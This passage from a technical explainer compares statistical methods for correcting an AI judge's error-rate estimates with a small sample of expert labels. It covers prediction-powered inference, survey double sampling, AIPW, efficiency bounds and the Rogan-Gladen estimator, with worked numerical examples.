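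One weight per judge may still be too crude. A judge could be reliable on programming questions but flag good essays more often than bad ones, so that its overall correlation with the experts is zero. Power tuning would then give it zero weight. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) constructs a similar numerical example, with predictions that are informative for half the items and misleading for the other half. PPI++ is no more precise with these predictions than without them. Using the predictions only for the informative half, and replacing the rest with zero, reduces the variance by up to 16%.

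Xu and Sun call the method filtered PPI. The estimate is exactly unbiased for any filter fixed in advance, as long as the developer applies it to both the labelled sample and the pool. Their rule keeps the items whose prediction and expected expert label are both above or both below their own averages. They prove that this gives a smaller variance than PPI++ if the filter is known. If the developer has to learn it from the same labels, the result holds only for large samples. The developer could also give each kind of question its own weight. With enough labels this does at least as well, because a filter is the special case where one weight is zero.

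Two other papers vary the weights in this way. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) ranks models from pairwise comparisons and gives each pair of models its own λ, so a judge that is unreliable on one pair has little influence there. In its simulations, the average weight approached 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) estimates performance on a particular kind of input and lets the weights on several auxiliary signals change with the input.

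### Accepting some bias for a smaller error

All the methods so far are designed to be unbiased, at least in large samples. A developer who needs many estimates from few labels may prefer to accept some bias. Suppose they want a separate error rate for each of 50 topics but have only a handful of expert labels per topic. The corrected estimates will be noisy, while the judge's own averages will be stable but biased.

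*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) compromises between the two. It first computes a power-tuned estimate for each topic, then moves it part of the way towards the judge's average for that topic, a step that statisticians call shrinkage. The share of the tuned estimate in the result is

ω / (ω + variance of the tuned estimate)

so the noisiest estimates move furthest. The constant ω (omega) is the same for all topics. The method picks the ω that minimises an estimate of the total squared error, which it can compute without knowing the true rates. When the judge's averages are close to the truth, ω is small and the estimates move a long way.

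Suppose the tuned estimate for one topic is 17% with a standard error of 8 points, the judge's average is 12%, and the judge underestimates the error rate by about 5 points on every topic. The best ω is then about 0.05², or 0.0025, so the tuned estimate gets a weight of 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0064), or 28%, and the combined estimate is 13.4%. The typical error falls from 8 points to about 4.2, but the combined estimate is 3.6 points too low on average. Because all 50 topics share this bias, averaging their estimates doesn't remove it. Shrinkage is therefore better for finding the topics with the most errors than for reporting an overall rate.

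The paper tested the method on the average star ratings of 200 products, using 20% of the reviews as the labelled sample. These are the mean squared errors, in thousandths:

| Method | Off-the-shelf predictor | Predictor trained on reviews of other products |
|---|---|---|
| Classical estimate | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Predictor's average alone | 41.3 | 3.9 |
| PPI | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| Power tuning | 10.6 | 6.3 |
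| Power tuning and shrinkage | 8.5 | 3.3 |

With the better predictor, the raw average beat both unbiased corrections, because its bias was smaller than their noise. Shrinkage did best on average in both columns, but with the better predictor, the classical estimate was still closer to the truth for about 19% of the products. Shrinkage also produces no confidence intervals yet, so it cannot replace PPI++ where a developer has to report a margin of error.

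Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the developer believes before seeing the data. Hofer and colleagues give every unknown share or average a weak prior, update it with the data, draw thousands of plausible values from the updated distributions, and combine them into an interval. For the PPI formula, the resulting intervals are practically identical to the usual ones, but the Bayesian method lets a developer change the formula without deriving a new variance.

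For judges that give yes-or-no verdicts, they propose a chain rule estimate:

(share wrong among flagged answers) × (share flagged in the pool) + (share wrong among passed answers) × (share passed in the pool)

In the example, the formula gives 22/26 × 12% + 14/174 × 88% = 17.2%. It is algebraically the same as PPI++ with the regression slope of 0.77 as the weight, so the weight needs no separate tuning. It also works for a judge that sometimes answers "unknown", since those answers can form a third group with its own error rate. The weak prior has the same effect as adding half a wrong answer and half an acceptable one to each group. It moves the estimate from 17.2% to 17.3%, so the bias it adds is negligible here.

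Cortinovis and Caron use a stronger prior, under which the judge's average error is probably close to zero. This pulls the estimated error towards zero and so biases the estimate, but their intervals keep the same large-sample coverage as PPI, whatever the prior. The intervals are shorter than PPI's when the judge's average error is small and longer when it is moderately large. With the recommended prior, the intervals return to PPI's when the error is very large. The method would probably help little in the running example, because the judge's average error of −5 points is 2.4 standard errors from zero.

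## What had survey statistics already worked out?

Survey statisticians have been combining cheap and expensive measurements since the 1930s. In 1937, researchers on a US government study needed to know how families spent their money. Finding out a family's spending took a long interview, but finding out its income took only a few questions. The researchers asked a large random sample of families about income and interviewed a much smaller sample, spread across the income classes, about spending. At a conference in Washington that April, the economist Milton Friedman asked the statistician Jerzy Neyman how large each sample should be. Neyman had no answer that day but published one in 1938.

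### Double sampling

Neyman called the design double sampling. The researcher measures a cheap variable on a large first sample and a costly variable on a small second sample drawn from the first. In the running example, the judge's verdict is the cheap variable and the expert label is the costly one.

Neyman's estimate multiplies each class's share of the population, estimated from the large sample, by the average of the costly variable in that class, from the small sample, and adds up the results. With two classes, flagged and passed, this is the chain rule estimate that Hofer and colleagues proposed for model judges in 2024. It came to 17.2% in the example. Neyman fixed the number of items to draw from each class, whereas in the example that number depends on chance.

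For a fixed budget, double sampling lowers the variance only if the cheap variable is cheap enough. In one of Neyman's numerical examples, the cheap variable cost a quarter as much as the costly one, and the best double sample had a variance 6% higher than if the surveyor had spent the whole budget on the costly variable. When Neyman reduced the cost to one fortieth, the variance was 32% lower.

The method soon became standard. Cochran's textbook *Sampling Techniques*, first published in 1953, has one chapter on regression estimators and another on double sampling. Most of this theory assumes that the small sample is drawn from the large one. *Double sampling*, a 2001 article from Statistics Canada, points out that this is not necessary and that the classical textbooks cover separate samples only in passing. PPI uses separate samples by default.

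### How to split the budget

Friedman's question has a simple answer for a judge and experts. Let M = n + N be the number of answers the judge reads, including the labelled ones. The variance of the power-tuned estimate is then

Var(Y) × ((1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/M)

The first term comes from the part of the expert labels that the judge's verdicts cannot predict, and only more expert labels reduce it. The second term comes from the part the verdicts can predict, and it shrinks as the judge evaluates more answers.

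One more expert label reduces the first term by about (1 − ρ²)/n², and one more verdict reduces the second by about ρ²/M². At the best split, the last dollar achieves the same reduction either way:

(1 − ρ²)/(n² × expert cost) = ρ²/(M² × judge cost)

Rearranging gives

n/M = √((1 − ρ²)/ρ² × judge cost/expert cost)

Suppose an expert label costs $20 and a judge verdict costs $0.02. With ρ² = 0.45, as in the example, n/M is √(1.22 × 0.001), or 0.035, so about one answer in 29 should go to an expert. A better judge justifies a larger pool of judged answers for each expert label. With ρ² = 0.8, about one answer in 63 would go to an expert.

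The developer in the example labelled one answer in 51, at a total cost of $4,204. The best split of that money is 204 labels and about 5,800 verdicts, but switching to it would narrow the margin of error by only about 0.02 percentage points. The exact split matters little as long as it is roughly right.

The same formula shows when judging more answers stops being worthwhile. At these prices, $20 buys either one expert label or 1,000 verdicts. With 200 labels and 2,000 judged answers, the 1,000 verdicts reduce the variance more than five times as much as the label. The two purchases become equally useful at a little over 5,000 judged answers. At 10,200, the label reduces the variance 3.5 times as much as the verdicts, and even unlimited free verdicts would narrow the margin by only 0.03 points.

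More expensive judges change the calculation. The table keeps ρ² at 0.45 and the expert's price at $20, and compares the best split with spending the same budget on experts alone:

| Cost of one verdict | Answers judged per expert label | Variance relative to experts alone |
|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | 29 | 58% |
| $0.20 | 9 | 65% |
| $2 | 2.9 | 91% |
| $5 | 1.8 | 116% |

The break-even price is about $3. If the answers do not exist yet, the cost of a verdict should include the cost of generating the answer it judges.

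The developer has to choose the split before knowing ρ². Neyman recommended a small preliminary survey but warned that it could use up too much of the budget. In his team's survey of Polish workers, the preliminary round had already taken more units from some small districts than the final design called for. A rough guess of ρ² is usually enough to choose the split. A developer who assumed ρ² = 0.2 would have the judge read 16 answers per expert label instead of 29, and the variance would be only about 1% above the minimum.

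### The difference and regression estimators

Neyman's estimate requires the surveyor to sort items into a few classes. In 1976 the statisticians Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published estimators that use a separate prediction for every item instead. Breidt and Opsomer (2017), in *Model-Assisted Survey Estimation with Modern Prediction Techniques*, write the simplest one, the difference estimator, as

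estimated total = (sum of the predictions over the whole population) + (sum of (Y − prediction)/π over the sample)

Here π is an item's chance of entering the sample. Dividing each sampled item's error by π scales the sample up to the population, so an error on an item with a 2% chance of selection counts as 50 errors.

This formula leads to PPI when the M judged answers are the population and the judge's verdict F is the prediction. Under simple random sampling, π is n/M for every answer, so dividing the total by M gives the average of F over all the answers plus the average of Y − F over the labelled ones. This is the PPI estimate, except that the average of F includes the labelled answers.

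The regression estimator adds one step. The surveyor fits a line, a + β × F, that predicts Y from F in the labelled sample, and uses the values on the line as the predictions. The errors of a least-squares line average to zero on the data used to fit it, so the correction term vanishes. What remains is

(average of Y over the labelled answers) + β × (average of F over all M answers − average of F over the labelled answers)

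In the example, β is 0.77 and the judge flagged 12.02% of all 10,200 answers. The estimate is 18% + 0.77 × (12.02% − 13%) = 17.25%, the same as with PPI++. The weight in PPI++ was slightly lower, at 0.75, only because that formula leaves the labelled answers out of the judge's average. The two weights differ by a factor of 1 + n/N.

Mozer matches the two vocabularies term by term. The main entries are:

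| PPI | Survey statistics |
|---|---|
| Judged pool | Population, or first-phase sample |
| Labelled sample | Sample, or second-phase sample |
| Judge's verdict | Prediction from a working model |
| Rectifier | Average residual |
| PPI estimate | Difference estimator |
| λ | Regression coefficient β |
| PPI++ | Generalised regression estimator (GREG) |
| "Valid whatever the quality of the predictions" | Design consistency |

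The predictions can also come from models other than a straight line. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) lists logistic regression, regression trees and random forests among the methods survey statisticians have used since. Breidt and Opsomer give one recipe for all of them: fit the model to the sample, predict every item in the population, and add the correction. They call this approach model-assisted because the model makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate is valid even if the model is wrong. Because the model is fitted to the same sample, the estimate is only approximately unbiased, in large samples.

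### Why the random draw is enough

This kind of validity comes from the random choice of sample, which the surveyor controls. In design-based inference, as Breidt and Opsomer explain, nothing else is random, because every item in the population has a fixed but unknown value. In most of statistics, by contrast, the data are random and the analyst assumes something about the process that generated them.

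Suppose a pool has only four answers. Experts would call the first two wrong, and the judge flags only the first, so the true error rate is 50% and the judge's rate is 25%. The developer picks two answers at random for expert review. There are six possible pairs:

- Three pairs include the second answer, which the judge missed. The judge's average error in each of these pairs is −50 points, so the estimate is 75%.
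- The other three pairs contain no disagreement, so the estimate is 25%.

The average over the six equally likely pairs is exactly 50%. The calculation requires no assumptions about the judge, so the average would still be right if the judge's mistakes depended on the topic, the length of the answer or anything else. Individual estimates are poor with only two labels.

The alternative is to rely on a model of the judge's errors. Breidt and Opsomer acknowledge that a correct model can give more precise estimates than a design-based method. But the surveyor then has to check the model separately for every quantity of interest.

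A random draw is safer than a sample chosen to look representative. In the 1920s the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to keep a sample of old census records. They selected 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the sample would match national averages on chosen characteristics. It matched those averages very well but differed drastically from the country in other features, such as distributions and correlations. A developer who hand-picks 200 answers to match the pool's mix of topics and lengths takes the same risk, because the judge's error rate on those answers may differ from its rate on the whole pool.

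Taking every tenth item from a list is also risky. Neyman described a survey that sampled houses by number in this way in a few villages, where house number 1 always belonged to the squire. A log of model answers can have similar patterns, for example if a test script repeats the same 50 prompts in order. Picking items by random number avoids the problem and takes almost no extra effort.

Design-based inference also makes the developer say which population the estimate describes. Under simple random sampling, Mozer gives the variance of the difference estimator for a fixed set of M answers as approximately

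(1 − n/M) × Var(F − Y)/n

This formula has no term for the judge's average, because the judge has read every answer in the set. The factor 1 − n/M accounts for the answers experts have already labelled, and it brings the variance to zero once they have labelled all of them. Suppose experts label 200 of a benchmark's 400 answers, and the error rates are those of the example. The margin is 2.9 points for the share of these 400 answers that experts would call wrong, and 4.8 points for the error rate in the stream they came from. With 200 labels from 10,000 answers, the two margins are almost the same. Mozer warns that an interval for one of these targets may not have the right coverage for the other.

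Mozer also argues, mistakenly in the case of separate samples, that the standard PPI variance formula omits the uncertainty from having only a sample of unlabelled items. In that case the term Var(F)/N, which appears in Mozer's own presentation of the formula, accounts for this uncertainty.

### How much of PPI was new?

Mozer complains that researchers who extended PPI have not fully acknowledged that its core estimators come from survey sampling. The criticism is less fair to the first PPI paper, in which Angelopoulos and colleagues state that their estimate of a mean is the difference estimator and that their technical results generalise tools from model-assisted surveys. They also note that the rectifier resembles corrections for missing data. Mani and colleagues accept Mozer's equivalence and add further precedents. They say that, for estimating a mean, PPI++ is largely identical to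 a method that Chaganty and colleagues proposed in 2018.

The formulas for estimating an error rate are old, but language models supply a new kind of prediction to use in them. The difference estimator needs a predictor that does not depend on the sample, and Breidt and Opsomer wrote in 2017 that survey statisticians rarely used it directly because they rarely had a good one. They mention one exception, a survey that updates figures from an earlier census. Otherwise, statisticians had to fit a model to the sample itself, usually using structured records such as age or region. A pretrained language model can read the answer itself and judge it before any expert has labelled anything. This makes it practical to use the difference estimator, which is the simplest of the old estimators and is guaranteed to be exactly unbiased.

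Angelopoulos and colleagues claim several other advances: their method covers any target that minimises a convex loss, gives intervals that hold at any sample size, and handles some changes in the distribution of the data. Mozer agrees that the range of targets is a contribution, and adds two more: PPI++ makes the weight on the predictions an explicit choice, and free software makes the methods easy to use. The range of targets also has a partial precedent in survey statistics. Breidt and Opsomer describe how survey statisticians estimate quantities defined as the solution of an equation, by first estimating the equation from the sample. PPI corrects the slope of a loss function by the same logic, but as a single procedure for black-box predictions.

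Researchers working on PPI have also answered a question that survey statisticians had left open. Mani and colleagues quote a 2020 survey sampling textbook, which states that the expectation and variance of the regression estimator cannot be calculated accurately. They derived an exact variance for PPI++ with a cross-fitted weight, which is possible because the judge is fixed in advance and the pool is so large that its average is effectively known.

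Survey statisticians have tools that PPI software mostly lacks, such as calibration, which adjusts the weight of each labelled answer until the sample matches the pool. In the example, the judge flagged 13% of the sample and 12% of the pool, so the developer would give each flagged answer a weight of 12/13 and each passed answer a weight of 88/87. The weighted error rate is 17.2%, the same as Neyman's estimate. The developer can reuse the weights for other questions about the same answers, such as the share with a serious error or the average time an expert needed to check an answer.

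Mozer also recommends routine checks from survey practice. One is the design effect, which is the variance of the corrected estimate divided by the variance of an estimate from the expert labels alone. It is 0.56 for PPI++ in the example, and a value above 1 would mean that using the judge made the estimate less precise. Another check compares the judge's average error across subgroups of the labelled sample to see whether the same correction suits all of them.

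Survey researchers are now borrowing methods from machine learning. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) combines a survey of real people with model predictions for a much larger file of records. Because many surveys reach some groups more easily than others, the paper uses a version of PPI that also applies the survey weights to the correction.

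## How precise can any corrected estimate be?

In the running example, PPI++ and the survey regression estimator both gave 17.25%, plus or minus about 4.0 points. A better formula might get a narrower interval from the same 200 expert labels. Statisticians who study missing data have derived a limit on how precise any such estimate can be, and a formula that reaches that limit.

### Expert labels as missing data

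The 200 labelled answers and the 10,000 pool answers can be combined into one table with M = 10,200 rows. Every row has a judge's verdict, F, but only 200 have an expert label, Y. The indicator R is 1 for rows with an expert label and 0 for the rest. The labelling probability p is the chance that R = 1, here 200/10,200, or 1 in 51.

How useful the 200 labels are depends on why the other 10,000 are missing. Labels are *missing completely at random* if every answer had the same chance of being labeled, which simple random sampling guarantees. They are *missing at random* if an answer's chance of being labeled depends only on facts recorded for every answer, such as its topic or verdict. This happens, for example, when a developer sends experts one in 20 flagged answers and one in 100 passed answers. Neither condition holds if the experts skip answers they find hard to grade, because the table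 doesn't record difficulty and hard answers probably contain more errors.

Most work on PPI assumes the first condition. The developer can label a fixed number of answers, or decide whether to label each answer by a separate random draw with probability p. Xu, Witten and Shojaie (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Semiparametrically Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning*, prove that the best achievable precision in large samples is the same for both designs.

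### Building the estimator

In 1994 Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao published a general method for incomplete data, now known as augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW). They wrote about missing explanatory variables, but Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2025), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, point out that the theory applies directly to missing outcomes such as expert labels. With the example's data it works like this:

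1. Weight each expert label by 1/p, so that it represents 51 answers. The 36 wrong answers then count as 1,836, which is 18% of 10,200. This is the classical estimate.
2. Choose a function g(F) that predicts the expert label from the verdict, and average it over all 10,200 answers. If g(F) is simply F, the average is 12.02%.
3. Add the weighted errors of the predictions. In the labelled sample, Y − F adds up to 36 − 26 = 10. Weighted by 51, this is 510, or 5% of 10,200, so the estimate is 17.02%.

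Steps 2 and 3 together give the formula

AIPW estimate = average over all M answers of [g(F) + (R/p) × (Y − g(F))]

An answer without an expert label has R = 0, so it contributes only its prediction. With g(F) = F, the estimator is the difference estimator from survey sampling. The PPI estimate was 17.00% because PPI leaves the labelled answers out of the judge's average. According to *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026), leaving them out has the same effect as multiplying every prediction by 1 + n/N before applying AIPW. The factor is 1.02 in the example, but it would be 2 if the pool were as small as the labelled sample.

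### Double robustness

When labels are missing at random, p differs between answers, and the formula uses each answer's own p. AIPW is then *doubly robust*, meaning that the estimate approaches the target as the data grow if either the predictions or the labelling probabilities are correct (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026).

Suppose half the answers are about mathematics, with an error rate of 30%, and half are essays, with an error rate of 6%. The target is 18%. Experts labelled 3% of the mathematics answers and 1% of the essays, so the plain average of their labels is about 24%. With large samples, AIPW gives these results:

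| Predicted error rates | Labelling probabilities used | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (30% and 6%) | Correct (3% and 1%) | 18% |
| Correct (30% and 6%) | Wrong (2% for both) | 18% |
| Wrong (12% for both) | Correct (3% and 1%) | 18% |
| Wrong (12% for both) | Wrong (2% for both) | 24% |

In the second row, the predictions are right on average within each topic, so their errors average to zero whatever the weights are. In the third row, the weights restore the correct mix of topics, so the average error of the bad predictions is measured correctly. In the last row, nothing corrects the surplus of mathematics labels.

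Medical researchers often have to guess why some patients' outcomes are missing, and both of their models may be wrong. A developer who draws the labelled sample at random is better off because they know the labelling probabilities exactly. As with PPI, any g fixed in advance then gives an exactly unbiased estimate, even in small samples. The judge's errors affect only the estimate's precision.

### The limit

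In large samples, the error of almost any standard estimator behaves like an average:

estimate − target ≈ average over all M answers of φ

Here φ (phi) is the *influence function*, which measures how far each answer moves the estimate up or down. Its average over repeated samples is zero. The variance of the estimate is therefore Var(φ)/M, and the most precise estimator is the one whose influence function varies least. Statisticians call that function the *efficient influence function* and the resulting variance the *efficiency bound*. The bound applies only to estimators that work whatever the true error rate is. This excludes, for example, a method that always reports 18%, which has no variance but is right only when the true rate is 18%.

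Chen and colleagues derive the efficient influence function for an error rate θ (theta), as part of their comparison of PPI with corrections based on sensitivity and specificity:

φ = E[Y | F] − θ + (R/p) × (Y − E[Y | F])

E[Y | F] is the expected expert label given the verdict. For a flagged answer, it is the share of flagged answers that experts would call wrong. The formula matches AIPW with g(F) = E[Y | F], so the best way to use a verdict is to replace it with E[Y | F].

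The reason is that Var(Y − g(F)) has two parts. One is the variation in expert labels among answers with the same verdict, which no function of the verdict can remove. The other is Var(g(F) − E[Y | F]), which is zero for the best g. Van der Laan and van der Laan show that a different choice of g raises the variance of the estimate above the bound by

(1 − n/M) × Var(g(F) − E[Y | F])/n

A judge whose scores are all one point too low doesn't make the corrected estimate less precise, because adding a constant doesn't change a variance. In the example, AIPW with the raw verdicts has a variance about 7% above the bound.

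To reach the bound, the developer estimates E[Y | F] from the labelled sample, so each flag counts as 0.846 of a wrong answer (22/26) and each pass as 0.080 (14/174). This is the chain rule estimate applied to all 10,200 answers, and it again gives 17.25%. The table shows how far one answer of each kind pulls this estimate, which is φ/M:

| Kind of answer | Number | Pull of one answer, in percentage points |
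|---|---|---|
| Flagged, no expert label | 1,200 | +0.007 |
| Passed, no expert label | 8,800 | −0.001 |
| Flagged, experts call it wrong | 22 | +0.08 |
| Flagged, experts accept it | 4 | −0.42 |
| Passed, experts call it wrong | 14 | +0.46 |
| Passed, experts accept it | 160 | −0.04 |

The variance is the sum of the squared pulls, and the 18 disagreements account for 88% of it. The margin is 4.0 points, the same as with PPI++. In large samples, no other formula can give a narrower valid interval from these verdicts and labels. To narrow the interval further, the developer would need more labels, a better judge or more information about each answer.

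### Scores with more than two levels

PPI++ reaches the bound here because the judge has only two verdicts. A straight line can pass through any two points, so the line 0.080 + 0.766 × F reproduces both shares exactly. PPI++ sets the slope, and the constant doesn't matter. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds for all yes-or-no verdicts. In their simulations, with judges whose sensitivity and specificity were between 60% and 80%, PPI++ and the efficient estimator gave almost identical intervals, typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain PPI.

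With scores from 1 to 5, the five expected labels need not lie on a line. Suppose a judge's scores relate to the experts' labels as follows:

| Judge's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers | 5% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Share experts call wrong | 95% | 90% | 40% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Best straight line | 90% | 67% | 44% | 21% | −2% |

The line underestimates the errors among answers with a score of 2 and overestimates them among those with a 4. With a very large pool, 200 expert labels would give an estimate about as precise as 356 expert labels alone under PPI++, and about as precise as 395 if the developer used the five shares directly.

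Chen and colleagues simulated a more extreme case, adapted from Ji and colleagues. Each of 2,000 items had a score of 1, 2 or 3 from the judge and a continuous quality rating from the experts. The experts' average rating was 1 for the lowest score and 2 for the middle one, and the researchers varied it from 3 to 9 for the top score. All the corrected methods kept roughly the right coverage. When the three averages lay on a line, their intervals were equally wide. As the top average rose, plain PPI became the least precise, PPI++ was in the middle, and the methods that learned a separate average for each score or a smooth curve did best. The variance formulas of Ji and colleagues indicate how large the differences are. With 10% of the items labelled, the interval widths, relative to the expert labels alone, are:

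| Experts' average at the top score | PPI | PPI++ | Best use of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 6 | 74% | 58% | 51% |
| 9 | 81% | 55% | 41% |

*Recalibration* converts raw scores into expected labels. The simplest kind fits a straight line, and van der Laan and van der Laan prove that this is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. They also study isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. It suits a judge that ranks answers well but uses its scale unevenly. In large samples, the resulting estimate is at least as precise as one based on any other non-decreasing transformation of the scores.

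Raw scores can make estimates much less accurate when their scale is unrelated to the experts'. Van der Laan and van der Laan estimated how often people preferred each of several language models, using 100 human labels and scores from publicly available evaluator models. The root-mean-square error was about 70 percentage points with plain PPI, compared with 3.8 for the human labels alone. Linear recalibration removed the problem, but its mean squared error was only 2.4% lower than that of the labels alone. The reduction was 9.8% on a second benchmark, where each item paired a correct answer with an incorrect one and the target was how often the correct answer came first.

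A mismatch of scales is also a problem for ppi_py, which limits λ to at most 1. That limit may be too low if the judge's scale is much more compressed than the experts'. AIPW with an unrestricted weight had a lower error than the package's PPI++ in 29 of 30 comparisons, which covered three scientific and census data sets at a range of sample sizes.

Fitting a step function (isotonic regression) is riskier than fitting a line when labels are scarce. With 20 labels, the 95% intervals from isotonic regression contained the true rate only 81% to 87% of the time. Leaving each label out of the fit that corrects it raised this to between 90.5% and 92.5%, but made the intervals wider and the errors larger.

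### Training a predictor on the same labels

The risk grows with the flexibility of the model. A large neural network could memorise all 200 expert labels. Its errors on the labelled sample would then be zero, the correction would vanish, and the estimate would be the network's uncorrected average. Cross-fitting prevents this. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine it with PPI for any kind of predictor. With 200 labels and ten folds, the method, often called cross-PPI, has three steps:

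1. Divide the labelled sample into ten groups of 20.
2. For each group, train a model on the other 180 labels, then use it to predict the 20 labels it hasn't seen and all the labels in the pool.
3. Average the ten models' predictions over the pool, and subtract the average error on the unseen labels.

For an error rate, this estimate is exactly unbiased, because no model is corrected with the labels it was trained on. The simpler alternative is to train one model on 100 labels and correct it with the other 100, but then each label is used for only one of the two steps. Zrnic and Candès compared the two methods on satellite images of the Amazon rainforest, with 319 to 957 trusted labels. Cross-PPI gave narrower intervals than either the split sample or the labels alone, and its intervals varied less across random divisions of the data.

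The interval needs an extra assumption because the errors being averaged are not independent. Each label helps train nine models and correct the tenth. Zrnic and Candès show that the usual kind of interval is still valid in large samples if training is stable, meaning that models trained on different samples make increasingly similar predictions as the samples grow. They acknowledge that stability is hard to verify for complex models, but coverage was satisfactory in their experiments.

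### Adding what else is known about each answer

The efficiency bound depends on the information the estimator uses. If the developer also records each answer's topic and length, written X, the best prediction becomes E[Y | F, X]. The bound falls if experts disagree with the judge more often on some topics than on others. Filters, combinations of several judges, and separate weights for each topic are all ways to approximate E[Y | F, X].

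By this argument, the judge's verdict would be redundant if we knew the expected expert label for every possible answer text, because the verdict is computed from that text. But 200 labels are too few to learn how the expected label depends on the text. Ji and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is valuable because it condenses the text into something that can be calibrated with a small sample.

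Recalibrated PPI, or RePPI, divides the expert labels into three parts. The first gives a rough estimate of the target. The second is used to train a flexible model that predicts, from the verdict and the features, what each expert label would contribute to the estimating equation (for an error rate, this amounts to predicting the label). The third is used to set a weight on the trained model, much like λ, and is combined with the pool to compute the estimate. The parts then swap roles, and the final estimate is the average of the three results. The weight limits the effect of a poor model, so in large samples the variance is never higher than with the labels alone. The estimate reaches the bound only if the model's predictions approach the true expected values.

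Ji and colleagues tested RePPI on three regression problems. In one, GPT-5.4 nano read wine reviews and rated each wine from 1 to 5, and the trusted labels were tasters' scores from 80 to 100. The goal was to estimate the relationship between price and the tasters' scores. Reaching a given interval width took 2,744 labeled wines with the expert labels alone, 2,625 with PPI++ and 2,163 with RePPI. Across four widths, RePPI needed about 18% to 21% fewer labels than PPI++. In the other two tests, on chest X-rays and toxic comments, it needed only about 4% to 6% fewer. At one width in the X-ray test, RePPI needed more labeled images than the labels alone did (4,315 versus 3,955), despite the large-sample guarantee.

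These tests used thousands of labels. A developer with only 200 who estimated the expected label separately for each of five scores in each of ten topics would have to make 50 estimates. Some groups might have no labels, and if the topics turned out to be irrelevant, splitting by topic and score would raise the variance by roughly a quarter. Fitting a line or using a few broad groups would be safer.

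Xu and colleagues describe a similar trade-off. Their "safe" estimator uses a fixed set of functions of the predictions and, in large samples, is never less precise than an estimate from the labels alone. Their "efficient" estimator adds more functions as the data grow and reaches the bound, but it requires stronger assumptions. Ji and colleagues found that the second approach could be numerically unstable.

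### An older estimator for regression

For regression coefficients, a method from 2000 can be more precise than the PPI methods of the 2020s. Two statisticians, both named Chen, designed it for studies that measure everyone cheaply and a few people accurately. Gronsbell, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Another look at statistical inference with machine learning-imputed data*, apply it to model predictions. For the relationship between answer length and errors, the developer fits three lines, one to the expert labels and two to the judge's verdicts (on the labelled sample and on all the answers), and computes

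slope from experts − weight × (judge's slope on the labelled sample − judge's slope on all answers)

Suppose the error rate found by experts rises by 3.4 points per 100 words, and the rate flagged by the judge rises by 1.4 points in the labelled sample but 1.0 point overall. With a weight of 0.75, the corrected slope is 3.4 − 0.75 × (1.4 − 1.0) = 3.1 points per 100 words. The regression method in the first PPI paper has almost the same form, with the weight fixed at 1.

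PPI++ and its relatives instead compare the judge's verdicts with the experts' regression line. If the judge's own line is flatter, the gap between the lines changes with length and adds noise. The older method fits a separate line to the judge's verdicts, which avoids this noise. Gronsbell and colleagues prove that in large samples the older method is never less precise than using the expert labels alone. They also prove that it is at least as precise as the best PPI variant if the regression model is correct for both the labels and the verdicts. This second result covers linear, logistic and similar regressions. If the model is wrong for either the labels or the verdicts, it isn't clear which method is better.

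Xu and colleagues prove that if a regression model is correct and the predictor uses only the variables already in it, no method can use the predictions to improve on the best estimate from the labels alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues found gains in simulated regressions, but they created the predictions by adding noise to the true labels, so the predictions contained information that the other variables did not. A judge that reads the whole answer can still help to estimate how errors vary with answer length, because the text contains information beyond its length.

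## Can the judge be corrected through its sensitivity and specificity instead?

PPI corrects the judge's average error without separating misses from false alarms. Epidemiologists usually treat the two separately. A blood test, for example, misses some cases and gives false alarms for some healthy people, and a laboratory can measure how often it does each. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen popularised a formula that uses these two rates to estimate the share of people who have the disease from the share who test positive.

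A judge's sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. In the running example, the sensitivity is 22/36, or 61.1%, and the specificity is 160/164, or 97.6%.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

The judge flags some answers that are wrong and some that are acceptable. If θ is the true error rate, then

share flagged = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

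Solving for θ gives

Rogan-Gladen estimate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge flagged 12% of the pool, so the estimate is (0.12 + 0.976 − 1)/(0.611 + 0.976 − 1) = 0.0956/0.587, or 16.3%.

The numerator is the share flagged minus the 2.4% that the judge would flag even if every answer were acceptable. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the gap between the judge's flag rate on wrong answers (61.1%) and on acceptable ones (2.4%). When the true error rate rises by 10 points, the share flagged rises by only 5.9, and dividing by J converts that back to 10. The division also multiplies chance errors by 1.7, and would multiply them by 10 if J were 0.1. If the judge flagged answers at random, J would be zero and no formula could recover the error rate from its flags.

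False alarms matter most when errors are rare. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (Rosin, Cole and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an antibody test with 100% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If 1% of people have antibodies, nearly 2% will test positive. Correcting for false alarms can also produce a negative prevalence. This happened in one of the paper's data sets, from North Carolina, because the share of positive tests was below the estimated false-alarm rate. The usual remedy is to report zero.

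The variance has one term for each of the three estimated shares:

variance = [flagged × (1 − flagged)/N + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/36 + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/164] / J²

Here 36 and 164 are the numbers of wrong and acceptable answers in the labelled sample. The 95% interval is 16.3% plus or minus 5.7 points, which is wider than the plus or minus 5.3 points from the expert labels alone. About 61% of the variance comes from the sensitivity, which the developer estimates from only 36 wrong answers. The pool of 10,000 contributes less than 4%.

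### A recipe for model judges

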